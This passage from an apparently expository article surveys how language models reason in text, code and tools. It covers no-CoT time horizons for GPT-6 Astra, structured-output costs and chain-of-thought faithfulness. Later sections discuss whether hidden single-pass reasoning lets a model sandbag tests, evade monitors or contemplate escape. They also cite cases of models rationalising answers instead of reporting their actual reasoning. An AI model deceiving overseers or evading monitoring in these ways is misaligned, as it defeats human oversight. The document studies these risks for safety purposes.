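This proof is less relevant to reasoning than it looks. Nobody can compute a random oracle, so consulting one is more like looking up a phone number than solving a problem. The oracle is an idealised hash function. But a real hash function scrambles data by a fixed procedure, and Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that a transformer could in principle work through that procedure in writing.

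The more useful argument is about cost. Lin and Xu group all the ways of carrying out the same algorithm into a class [y]. A strategy is feasible for a model M with a budget of B tokens if at least one version of it fits:

$$[y] \in \text{supp}_B(M) \iff \exists\, y' \in [y] : M(y' \mid x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \text{cost}(y') \le B$$

The token count includes the question, everything the model writes and everything the tools return. A program can check ten million numbers with a loop of a few dozen tokens, while a written trace needs a line for every number. So for any token limit, a large enough problem will have strategies that fit as programs but not as prose.

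Lin and Xu treat the program's length as constant, which is only true if the model doesn't have to write out the data. In one of their examples, a single call to a library function solves a system of 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns, whereas working through the solution in words would take on the order of a billion operations. But the system has a million coefficients, so the program is short only if it can read them from a file and the model doesn't have to copy them in. Similarly, the program above for the cups saves the model from writing out the arrangements but not from copying the swaps.

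To test their theory, they trained Qwen3-8B to use a Python interpreter and gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 very hard competition problems. Of the 512 problems, 15.4% were solved only by the model with the interpreter, and 1.8% only by the text-only model. The text-only model appears to be the original Qwen3-8B, which had not had the same reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may be due to training rather than the tool.

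The tool also helped with problems that no standard algorithm solves. On the problems that another model rated most abstract, the advantage was still about 9 points. In one case, the model derived a value from a simple example, tested it numerically on others, and then began constructing a proof. This kind of work mixes text and code, and the code helps the model choose what to try next.

Training also affects how much of the reasoning goes into tools. Lin and Xu gave the model a small incentive to use code earlier. On the 2025 AIME, its first call then came about 1,000 tokens into the response instead of about 4,000, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy did not measurably change. A developer could therefore shift a model's work from text to tool calls for reasons unrelated to getting better answers.

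### A tool that runs nothing

In March 2025, Anthropic described a tool called "think" that uses the format of a tool call without its usual function. Willison (2025) reproduces its definition in *The "think" tool*. The tool takes a single argument, a piece of text named `thought`, and according to the description given to the model, it will not obtain new information or change any data. "This tool does nothing at all," Willison writes, and a call to it only leaves the thought in the log. The tool amounts to a ReAct thought in the form of a tool call.

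The tool let Claude 3.7 Sonnet stop and reason in the middle of a task. The model's ordinary reasoning, which Anthropic calls extended thinking, came before it began its response, so before it had seen any tool results. Anthropic tested both on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the model has to follow company policy. In the airline part, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 37.0% with neither to 57.0% with the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about customers' requests. Without those examples, the tool helped much less, about as much as extended thinking. In the retail part, where the policies are simpler, the tool alone raised the rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. A similar tool improved results on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, by an average of 1.6%.

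The tool executes nothing, so these gains must come from what the model wrote, the extra forward passes it took to write it, or the examples in the prompt. In the airline test, the tool and extended thinking performed similarly until the researchers showed the model examples of what to write, which suggests that what the model writes matters more than where it writes it. But Anthropic did not report testing extended thinking with the same examples, or the tool with meaningless text in place of thoughts, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the words themselves helped. Any advantage of using a separate tool was also short-lived, since Anthropic has improved extended thinking and now recommends it over the tool in most cases.

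The argument from causal binding does not apply to the "think" tool, even though its calls appear in the same log as calls that search a database or change a booking. No interpreter uses the thought to compute the next step, so the model can write that a fare is not refundable and then issue the refund in its next call.

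## How much models can do without writing anything down

All four views depend on how much a model can work out before it writes its first token. A model that can work out very little needs written steps or a program for anything hard, but the trace becomes optional for many tasks if the model can work out a lot. Researchers measure this ability as a no-CoT time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model solves 50% of the time without writing any reasoning.

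### Measuring a no-CoT time horizon

Researchers choose problems for which they know or can estimate how long a person needs, then make the model answer immediately. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, told the model to put its final answer in its first token, and checked that OpenAI's software had counted no reasoning tokens. Short answers make the test stricter, because a model can do some of its reasoning while writing a long one.

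Success usually falls as problems get longer, so the researchers fit a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T)^k}$$

At t = T the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so T is the time horizon. The number k sets how steeply that chance falls as problems get longer.

Suppose a model solves 80% of two-minute problems and 20% of 32-minute problems. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short problems and 1 to 4 on the long ones. On this curve the odds equal (T/t)<sup>k</sup>, which gives two equations:

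$$(T/2)^k = 4, \qquad (T/32)^k = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Dividing one by the other gives 16<sup>k</sup> = 16, so k is 1 and T is 8 minutes. In a real study, researchers fit the curve to thousands of problems, then refit it many times on random resamples of the data to see how much the answer changes.

Eight minutes is how long a person takes, while the model answers almost immediately. It also doesn't measure how many steps the model takes. Someone who spends half an hour on a competition problem may spend most of it looking for the right idea, and a model that recognises the type of problem may then need only a few steps. A long horizon is therefore compatible with the theoretical limit on what one forward pass can do.

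### From Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra

In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tested how well recent models could do mathematics without writing out their reasoning. He reports in Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems right without filler, and 51% when he put filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. His tests also included the three-fact questions on which Gemini 3 Pro scored only 18% without filler. Researchers call questions that require a chain of facts multi-hop questions.

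Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that no-CoT horizons had doubled roughly once a year over several generations of models. Horizons on software tasks where models could write out their reasoning had doubled about every 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4, which the researchers attribute to most of the progress since then coming from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning in a single pass. At the slow end of their estimate, no-CoT horizons would reach almost ten minutes by 2030.

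GPT-6 Astra may have passed that point in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measured Astra's no-CoT horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports both figures in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its account of the model's safety tests. The 8.6-fold increase is about 3.1 doublings, which would have taken three years at the earlier rate.

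AISI warned that it had little time for testing and that its estimate may be inflated by contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training. Astra could then have remembered those answers instead of working them out, and the curve doesn't show which it did.

### Why the estimates range from minutes to hours

A second group ran Astra on 37 sets of tasks from the Redwood study and found a different problem, described in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon* (2026). Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the sets, while its predecessor GPT-5.5 had done so on four. When a model gets nearly everything right on some sets and does badly on others that take people no more time, the time people need predicts the model's success poorly, and the fitted curve becomes almost flat. On the 31 sets with short answers, the curve crossed 50% at 2.5 hours, with a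 95% range from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the suite.

The researchers tried to correct for this by adding ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail them all. The estimated horizon fell to 18.7 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. When they removed the sets that Astra had mastered, the estimate was 9.2 minutes. They guess that the horizon is 15 to 40 minutes.

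The estimate depends heavily on the imaginary tasks. With one imaginary set starting at two hours, the middle estimate is 1.1 hours, and with twenty sets it is 16 minutes. A commenter on the post objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail every task of two hours or more, and proposed concluding only that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes. This seems right. The range for GPT-5.5 was also very wide, from 0.84 to 62 minutes around an estimate of 3.0, so the horizons alone are weak evidence of a jump between the two models.

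The scores on individual tasks are better evidence. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, and its average score was 19.5 points higher. The gains were very uneven, though:

| Task | GPT-5.5, % right | Astra, % right | Astra's horizon on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (finding the rule behind a series of grids) | 1 | 55 | 5.7 minutes |
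| Sudoku | 25 | 31 | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 | 1.2 minutes |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 | 28 seconds |
| KenKen (a number puzzle with arithmetic clues) | 3 | 15 | 15 seconds |

The 24-minute horizon for mathematics is close to AISI's 30.9 minutes, although contamination could have raised both. The very short horizons for Sudoku and KenKen fit the theory. In these puzzles a solver tries a number, works out what follows and often has to backtrack, so each step depends on the ones before. A person can do many such steps in a few minutes.

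Sixteen of the sets each gave a usable horizon, with a median of two to three minutes. These sixteen exclude every set Astra had nearly mastered, so comparing their median with GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes, as an appendix to the post suggests, is biased against Astra. That comparison would imply that almost nothing had changed.

Astra also became less reliable on quite short tasks. The curve that crosses 50% at 18.7 minutes has a k of 0.554, and solving the formula for an 80% chance of success gives

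$$T_{80} = 18.7 \times 4^{-1/0.554} \approx 1.5 \text{ minutes}$$

Without writing out its reasoning, Astra is right four times out of five on tasks that take people about a minute and a half. To be that reliable on longer tasks, it needs to write.

When the researchers added filler to the prompt, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 500, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points. A horizon measured without filler therefore probably understates how much mathematics Astra can do without showing its working. The effect depends on the task, since counting to ten lowered Astra's score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by 14 points.

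### Questions that were not in the training data

Subramani at first suspected contamination, because he couldn't see how a model of roughly ordinary depth could solve half-hour problems in its head. To check, he wrote new multi-hop questions. One asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name is on the international airport of a certain city, and the versions of the question differ in how they identify that city:

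| How the question identifies the city | Astra, % right | GPT-5.6 Sol, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, but on the longest river flowing through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, but through the birth city of Albert Einstein | 20 | 0 |

Each row adds a fact that the model has to recall before it can use the next one. Subramani ran each version 20 or 50 times, so the difference between 70% and 62% could be chance, but the overall decline is clear. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 of his questions. He estimates that when some of the facts are fairly rare, Astra can manage about four or five hops and Sol two or three.

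A model might sometimes guess the answer without going through every step, though Subramani thinks this is unlikely for most of these questions. His sample is also small and informal. But contamination can hardly explain answers to questions he had just made up, so at least part of Astra's improvement is real.

The results also show that a single horizon can be misleading. Subramani thinks people who know the relevant facts could answer all of these questions in under two minutes, yet Astra usually fails the last one. It also failed all 20 attempts at decoding a short message from one worked example. According to a comment on the LessWrong version of *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5.5 could not reliably do the simpler task of counting down while replacing multiples of 7 with another word, even for numbers below 100.

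### Why the ability rose

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives three reasons why the company can rely less and less on reading traces, and attributes the change mainly to better models. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other models and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, their no-CoT ability is growing: as pretraining improves, models become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

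The usual measure of how well pretraining has worked is perplexity. If a model gives probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub> to the N tokens that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. There is good reason to expect models with lower perplexity to reason better without a chain of thought, because pretraining gives them practice at doing small pieces of reasoning in their hidden states. For example, a text may state the result of a sum without the working, and the model has only one pass in which to predict it.

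But pretraining had been improving for years, and no-CoT horizons had doubled only about once a year. Critics of OpenAI's account argue that the jump to Astra is too big for better pretraining alone to explain. Contamination or weak horizon estimates could explain some of the excess, but not Subramani's results.

Subramani makes a more basic objection, that calling a model more intelligent doesn't explain how it fits more steps into a pass. He suspects the explanation is recurrent depth, which Kahn reports OpenAI used for part of Astra. If a fact is stored in early layers but the need for it only emerges in a later layer, an ordinary model can't retrieve the fact until it writes something. A looped model can retrieve it when it runs through those layers again, and it can carry back much more information than one token holds.

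This would reconcile the results with Pachocki's statement that the depth of OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Going from two or three hops to four or five is also only about a doubling, but the match may be a coincidence, since OpenAI has not published the depth of either Astra or Sol. Looping is also a less obvious explanation for the large gains in mathematics, where finding the right approach may matter more than how many facts a model can connect in a row.

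OpenAI has since given a more mixed account. According to Inc. Russia, its researchers studied models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and linked the declining transparency of their reasoning to architecture, training methods and attempts to save computation, as well as to greater ability. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so a company serving millions of requests has a financial reason to prefer the larger one.

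Greater ability and a new architecture are compatible explanations. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026), OpenAI's change of architecture seems to make its models more capable and may also make their reasoning less transparent. If so, looping would be one cause of the greater ability.

OpenAI could separate the two by training one model with loops and one without until both had the same perplexity, then testing them without written reasoning. If they scored about the same, Pachocki's explanation would look right. If the looped model scored clearly higher, the loops would be adding something beyond better prediction. The answer matters because a developer can avoid an ability that depends on loops by giving them up, but an ability that comes with better pretraining will probably appear in every stronger model, including those from companies that promise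 not to change the architecture.

### How much still depends on writing

Even Astra needs to write to solve long problems. For one of its monitoring tests, OpenAI wanted mathematics problems that Astra could not solve without written reasoning, and selected ones that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens. The older trends also suggest that models were coming to depend more on writing, even as they got better at working without it. If horizons with written reasoning double twice a year and those without it double once, the ratio between them doubles every year. Astra may be an exception to this trend, but showing that would require measuring both of its horizons on the same tasks.

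OpenAI found that Astra tends to produce shorter reasoning traces than its predecessor, including more that are empty or nearly empty, and says the model seems less dependent on putting its reasoning into words and less likely to do so. On problems it can solve without a chain of thought, then, writing a trace has become a habit that training could remove. Korbak and colleagues thought overseers should have less confidence in this case.

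A single-pass test may also understate what an agent can do with no reasoning trace. One commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon* points out that a model can repeat a short stretch of hidden reasoning any number of times during a long task. Each tool call returns a result that the next stretch can start from, and the model can save information to a file for later use.

Whether a few minutes of hidden reasoning are dangerous depends on what a model would have to work out. The same commenter thinks four minutes would be plenty for a person to wonder about escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to explore it. Another replied that even 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough to make ambitious long-term plans or evade good monitors if the companies were competent, but found the trend extremely concerning. Subramani guesses that deliberately failing a test takes at most three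 hops, that doing so without being caught by people looking for it takes many more, and that escaping a company's control takes a lot. If he is right, Astra can already deliberately fail a test without writing anything down. AISI concluded that Astra's single-pass reasoning could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it succeeds.

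## What tool use adds to performance and what it takes away

When a model hands a calculation to Python, it writes code instead of sentences, and the interpreter carries out the steps instead of the model. If code is a better notation for reasoning, models should write their traces in it even without an interpreter, but if the gain in performance comes from execution, the notation matters little.

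### Notation or execution

A paper from the 2026 ICML conference, *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separates the two explanations by having models solve the same problems in three ways:

- **Prose:** the model reasons in words, without writing code, and gives an answer.
- **Simulated code:** the model writes a Python program, then works through it in words to find out what it would return.
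- **Executed code:** a Python interpreter runs the program that the model wrote for the simulation.

The 1,113 problems covered 40 kinds of task, such as arithmetic, shortest paths and the travelling-salesman problem. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempted each problem three times.

| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Prose | 17.21 |
| Simulated code | 17.37 |
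| Executed code | 48.84 |

Changing the notation made almost no difference (an estimated 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% range from −0.30 to 0.61), while running the program added more than 31 points.

The gap between simulated and executed code has two parts. Let C mean that the program returns the right answer when Python runs it. Let e be the chance that the model simulates such a program wrongly, and r the chance that it reaches the right answer although the program does not. Then

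$$\text{Acc}_{\text{executed}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{simulated}} = \Pr(C)\,e - \Pr(\neg C)\,r$$

The first term was 33.08% and the second 1.61%, a difference of 31.47 points. The model almost never noticed and corrected for a bug while working through its own program. The 1.61% is an upper limit on how often it did, because the model might have ignored the program and answered from the question.

Equal scores don't prove that code and prose contain the same information, so the researchers also had a model translate its programs into ordinary language. They then gave it the question with this translation, with its original prose reasoning, or with neither. On 1,000 problems for each of three models, both kinds of prose helped, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. They concluded that the code had kept the information that mattered for the answer.

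The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence on execution. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 39.0% right from the question alone, 56.5% with its original prose and 52.0% with the translation. The translation scored below the original however many examples the translation prompt included, by 13 points with no examples and 6 with five. The paper's mathematical argument for code is also inconclusive, because it rests on the assumption that whatever prose adds to the core of a solution is noise.

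The gain from execution also looks smaller in newer models. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% with prose, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but these scores cover only 330, 158 and 138 of the 350 attempts, respectively. Counting the missing attempts as wrong would reverse the order, with scores of 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, so the Opus result is weak evidence about the effect of either notation or execution.

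### Right answers with weaker arguments

Suppose someone asks for the smallest value of x + 1/x when x is positive. A model with Python can try a million values and report that the smallest result is 2, at x = 1. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out a smaller value somewhere between the numbers it tried. A short derivation does:

$$x + \frac{1}{x} - 2 = \left(\sqrt{x} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{x}}\right)^2 \ge 0$$

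Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, use the term "tool-induced myopia" for the tendency to replace such derivations with computation. They tested seven models, with and without a code interpreter, on 1,000 competition problems, drawn from 1,679 for which another model had judged Python useful but not sufficient. GPT-5 then compared pairs of solutions that had reached the right answer, checking for unjustified steps, unsupported assumptions, invalid strategies and calculation errors.

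| Model | Right answers without tool (%) | Right answers with tool (%) | Judge preferred the solution without the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 54.4 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 |

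On average, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the tool, but the judge preferred the solutions without it in 52.4% of comparisons. This trade-off between answers and arguments is common in these results but not inevitable. The two models that gained by far the most right answers, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, do not show it. The judge was almost evenly split on o4-mini and clearly preferred Claude's solutions with the tool.

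All seven models also left out more of the steps in a reference solution with the tool, and the share of missing steps rose by between 0.7 and 5 points. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can penalise a valid proof that takes a different route. The models also made fewer arithmetic errors with the tool, but more errors in logic, assumptions and strategy.

Solutions with more tool calls tended to have weaker arguments. Harder problems probably lead to more calls, though, so the calls may not have caused all of the decline. The researchers also read ten solutions per model that their measures had flagged as especially suspicious, and found the problem in 54.3% of them. Because the solutions were selected this way, the figure is not an estimate of the overall rate.

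Telling GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" improved its arguments but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model to prefer proper derivations worked better. The researchers used pairs of solutions with the same results, one with a proper derivation and one that relied on the tool. Accuracy rose slightly, to 27.6%, and the judge preferred the new solutions to those of the untrained model with the tool in 58.2% of comparisons. But an automatic grader that scores individual steps rated them lower, at 83.3% compared with 85.9%. That grader gives its highest scores to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini and much lower ones to GPT-5, so it may be unreliable for long solutions.

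### When a tool returns evidence instead of an answer

An interpreter can print exactly the number a user wants, but many tools return measurements from which the model still has to draw a conclusion. Rajesh, T V and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis*, tested how well models do this. In one task, a piece of music changes key, and the model has to say whether the new key is major or minor. The researchers varied how much the tool's report left for the model to work out:

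| Steps left to the model | What the report contains | Accuracy of three open-weight models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | The new key is major | 100 |
| One | The original key and the new key, such as D major | 57–81 |
| Two | The chord that leads into the new key | 0–26 |
| Three | The notes of that chord | 0 |

For example, the notes A, C sharp, E and G form the chord A7, which leads to D. If the piece began in G major, the chord on D is normally major, and so is the new key. An item counted as correct only if the model answered both its major and minor versions correctly, so guessing would score 25%.

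The drop after one step is the most informative, because all three models correctly identified keys as major or minor every time when asked directly. They had the knowledge but often failed to apply it to the report. Failures at greater depths are harder to interpret, because none of the five models in the study could reliably name a chord from its notes.

Newer models with more reasoning ability may largely avoid the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 15% with two steps left, but Gemini 3.6 Flash, which reasons before it answers, scored 86% with two steps left and 82% with three. Gemini 3.6 Flash was not tested with its reasoning turned off, so something other than reasoning could explain the improvement.

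Writing down an intermediate conclusion helped only sometimes. Qwen2.5-Omni summarised the report and then answered from its summary alone. On a task about how musical phrases end, this raised accuracy with two steps left from 17% to 42%. On a task about the structure of a piece, it lowered accuracy from 90% to 38%, because the summaries left out a number that the model needed later. This tests lossy summaries more than written reasoning, since an ordinary reasoning trace would have left the original report available.

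All five models also repeated the tool's conclusion when the researchers falsified it. Giving them the recording as well did not help. On real guitar recordings, the open-weight models could identify the key from the audio in 50% to 62% of cases, but they adopted a false key from the tool 33% to 100% of the time. A report that states the answer removes the risk that the model will derive it incorrectly, but makes the result depend on the tool's accuracy.

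### When a tool call leaves no room for working

Software can act on a tool call only if it follows a fixed format, usually JSON, which arranges information in labelled fields. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported large losses in performance when models had to use such formats, and researchers have argued since then about whether filling in the fields interferes with reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in ordinary text and 49.3% when it had to use a specified JSON layout. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 89% either way.

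Some of the losses had mundane causes. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field on a task of joining the last letters of several names, so it answered before doing any written reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, but about 60% of its JSON responses there had formatting errors.

In November 2024, Will Kurt of .txt, a company that develops software for structured output, published a rebuttal titled *Say What You Mean*. He argued that the comparisons were unfair because the prompts for ordinary text and JSON differed. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. When Kurt improved the prompts and made them match, Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher with an enforced format on all three disputed tasks. On the last-letter task, it scored 77% with the format and 73% without. Kurt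 had a commercial interest in this result and tested only one model. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, an independent reply, found his case compelling for that model but still concluded that formats can reduce performance.

Newer tests distinguish between asking for a format and enforcing it. Constrained decoding enforces a format by blocking any token that would break it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on the same prompts with and without this blocking. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost little or no accuracy when only asked for a format. Letting models reason freely before formatting the answer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

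There is a mathematical reason why enforcing a format on the answer alone should be harmless. Suppose a model has finished its reasoning, and let P(y\*) be the probability that it now writes the right answer in the required format. At each token t of that answer, let Z<sub>t</sub> be the total probability of the tokens that the format allows. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show that blocking the others changes the probability to

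$$P_C(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(y^*)$$

Each Z is at most 1, so the probability of the right answer cannot fall. If a model would give the right answer 60% of the time and break the format with its first token 20% of the time, blocking that token raises the 60% to 0.6/0.8, or 75%. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on eleven open-weight models, enforcing a format matched or improved accuracy as long as the prompt and expected format stayed the same. But the proof assumes the reasoning is fixed, so it does not apply when the format also restricts the reasoning. They say enforcing the format could then help or hurt.

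*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. It is hard to give one figure for a format's effect on accuracy, because the effect depends on the model and probably on how much of the response the format covers.

The results most relevant to tool use come from Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*. He gave GPT-4o-mini 100 difficult competition problems and varied the way it had to respond:

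| Response | Correct answers (%) | Typical length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 60 | 752 |
| Any valid JSON | 51 | 436 |
| A long, detailed JSON layout | 34 | 852 |
| A compulsory tool call | 10 | 328 |

When the model had to make a tool call, it wrote only the call's arguments and skipped the reasoning that would usually come first. When the call was optional, the model used the tool in only 8 of 100 cases and scored 57%. The difficulty therefore came from the compulsory call, which removed the place where the model did its working, and not from the problems or the mere presence of a tool.

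Stronger models can often cope with a detailed layout. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 88.7% to 52.5%, although much of this loss came from responses cut off by the token limit. Lee and colleagues had found no such loss in the same model with other problems and layouts. GPT-4o-mini, however, still lost 28 points even when Fan gave it enough tokens to finish. In a similar test, it recovered 87% of its loss by reasoning first and converting the result to JSON afterwards.

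### Olympiad proofs and coloured grids

Controlled experiments can change one thing at a time, but they use small problems. In two well-known contests with much harder problems, researchers have moved from a formal medium to ordinary language.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, so a computer could check every step. Together with a separate system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, kept to the contestants' time limit and scored 35 points, enough for gold.

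The change of language does not account for the whole improvement. The problems were also different, the underlying models were stronger, and developers had learned to train them to reason for much longer. Formal systems had improved too. Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle, which combines informal reasoning with Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems. Working in prose removed the need to translate the questions, but people then had to grade the proofs. The Lean system from *Goedel-Architect*, described earlier, is an example of the mixed practice of 2026, in which systems reason in words and write proofs in Lean.

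Jeremy Berman made a similar change on ARC-AGI's coloured-grid puzzles, which each come with a few solved examples. In December 2024, he had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write candidate rules as Python functions, tested them on the examples and had the model revise the best ones. This scored 53.6% on the original ARC-AGI. In September 2025, he kept the cycle of testing and revision but had the model write the rules in English, and scored 79.6%. The new system scored 29.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. He argued that some rules are easy to describe in a sentence but awkward to program.

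Berman had also replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Grok 4, a much stronger reasoning model. Grok 4 alone scored about 67% on the original puzzles and 16% on ARC-AGI-2, so the new model probably accounts for much of the improvement. A model also has to interpret a rule written in English, and can misapply it. Berman's system looks less impressive now that newer models are out. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved more than half of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in its no-CoT tests without writing any rule.

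### Which medium suits which task

Executing code has the clearest advantage when a procedure can be stated exactly but takes many steps to carry out. In the ICML experiment, running the program instead of simulating it raised accuracy from 16.8% to 69.7% on the hardest optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, and from 47.3% to 86.2% on basic arithmetic. But every method scored zero on ten of the 40 tasks, including some that involved sorting. Python can sort a list easily, so the fault probably lay in the programs, the wording of the tasks or the scoring.

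Strict formats work well when the set of possible answers is fixed. Tam and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash was considerably better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases in JSON mode. A format can exclude answers that are not on the list, which matters more for classification than for derivation.

Models do better reasoning in prose when they have to work out what to put into a tool call, as GPT-4o-mini's fall from 60% to 10% shows. Reasoning in prose also often produces better explanations of mathematical answers, according to one model acting as judge. Berman's results suggest that English works better than code for rules that are hard to program, but a fair test would give the same model the same number of attempts in each.

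Whether to write a proof in Lean or in words depends on who has to check it. Lean suits a long proof that nobody wants to check by hand. A proof in words is easier to start and can show why a result is true, but its reader has to find any mistakes.

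## Whether a reasoning trace reports the reasoning

A reader can check a written proof by deciding whether each step is valid, without knowing how the author found it. Someone overseeing a model also wants to know whether the written steps actually produced the answer. If they never did, losing the trace deprives the overseer of less than it seems.

### What faithfulness requires

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors behind an answer and correctly describes how they led to it. A trace can meet this standard without mentioning every operation in the network.

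They break the standard into four conditions. In one of their examples, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. In a good trace, the model works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Each step has to be causally relevant, so if the model would still answer 30 after someone changed the 13 to 16, that step had no effect on the answer. The answer also has to depend on the steps. If the question includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the line, the answer came from the question even though the trace looks like a calculation. The trace must also be complete, leaving out no important cause, and sound, following accepted standards such as logic.

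Barez and colleagues grant that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, yet they include soundness among their four jointly necessary conditions. It seems better to leave soundness out, since an accurate record of a mistake is one of the most useful things a trace can provide.

### Computation or justification

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a trace that the model uses to compute its answer from one that justifies an answer it has already reached. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls these CoT-as-computation and CoT-as-rationalisation. A model produces the first kind when it writes out the order of the shuffled cups after every swap, and the second when it recognises a quiz question, settles on the answer and then writes a paragraph to support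 it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) draws the difference as two routes from the prompt P to the answer A, one through the trace C and one around it:

$$P \to C \to A \qquad\qquad P \to A$$

A model can solve a problem through a shortcut while also following the written steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment by Dutta and colleagues in which models did both, and the two pathways converged in the later layers.

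By looking inside a model, researchers have found it justifying an answer instead of reporting how it reached it. In a case that Barez and colleagues describe, a prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. In its trace, the model derived 4 in several steps, one of which gave a cosine as 0.8. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up roughly what numbers of that size add up to. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits. It gave this explanation after answering, not in a reasoning trace, but the case shows how readily a model describes a textbook method it didn't use.

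### The hint test

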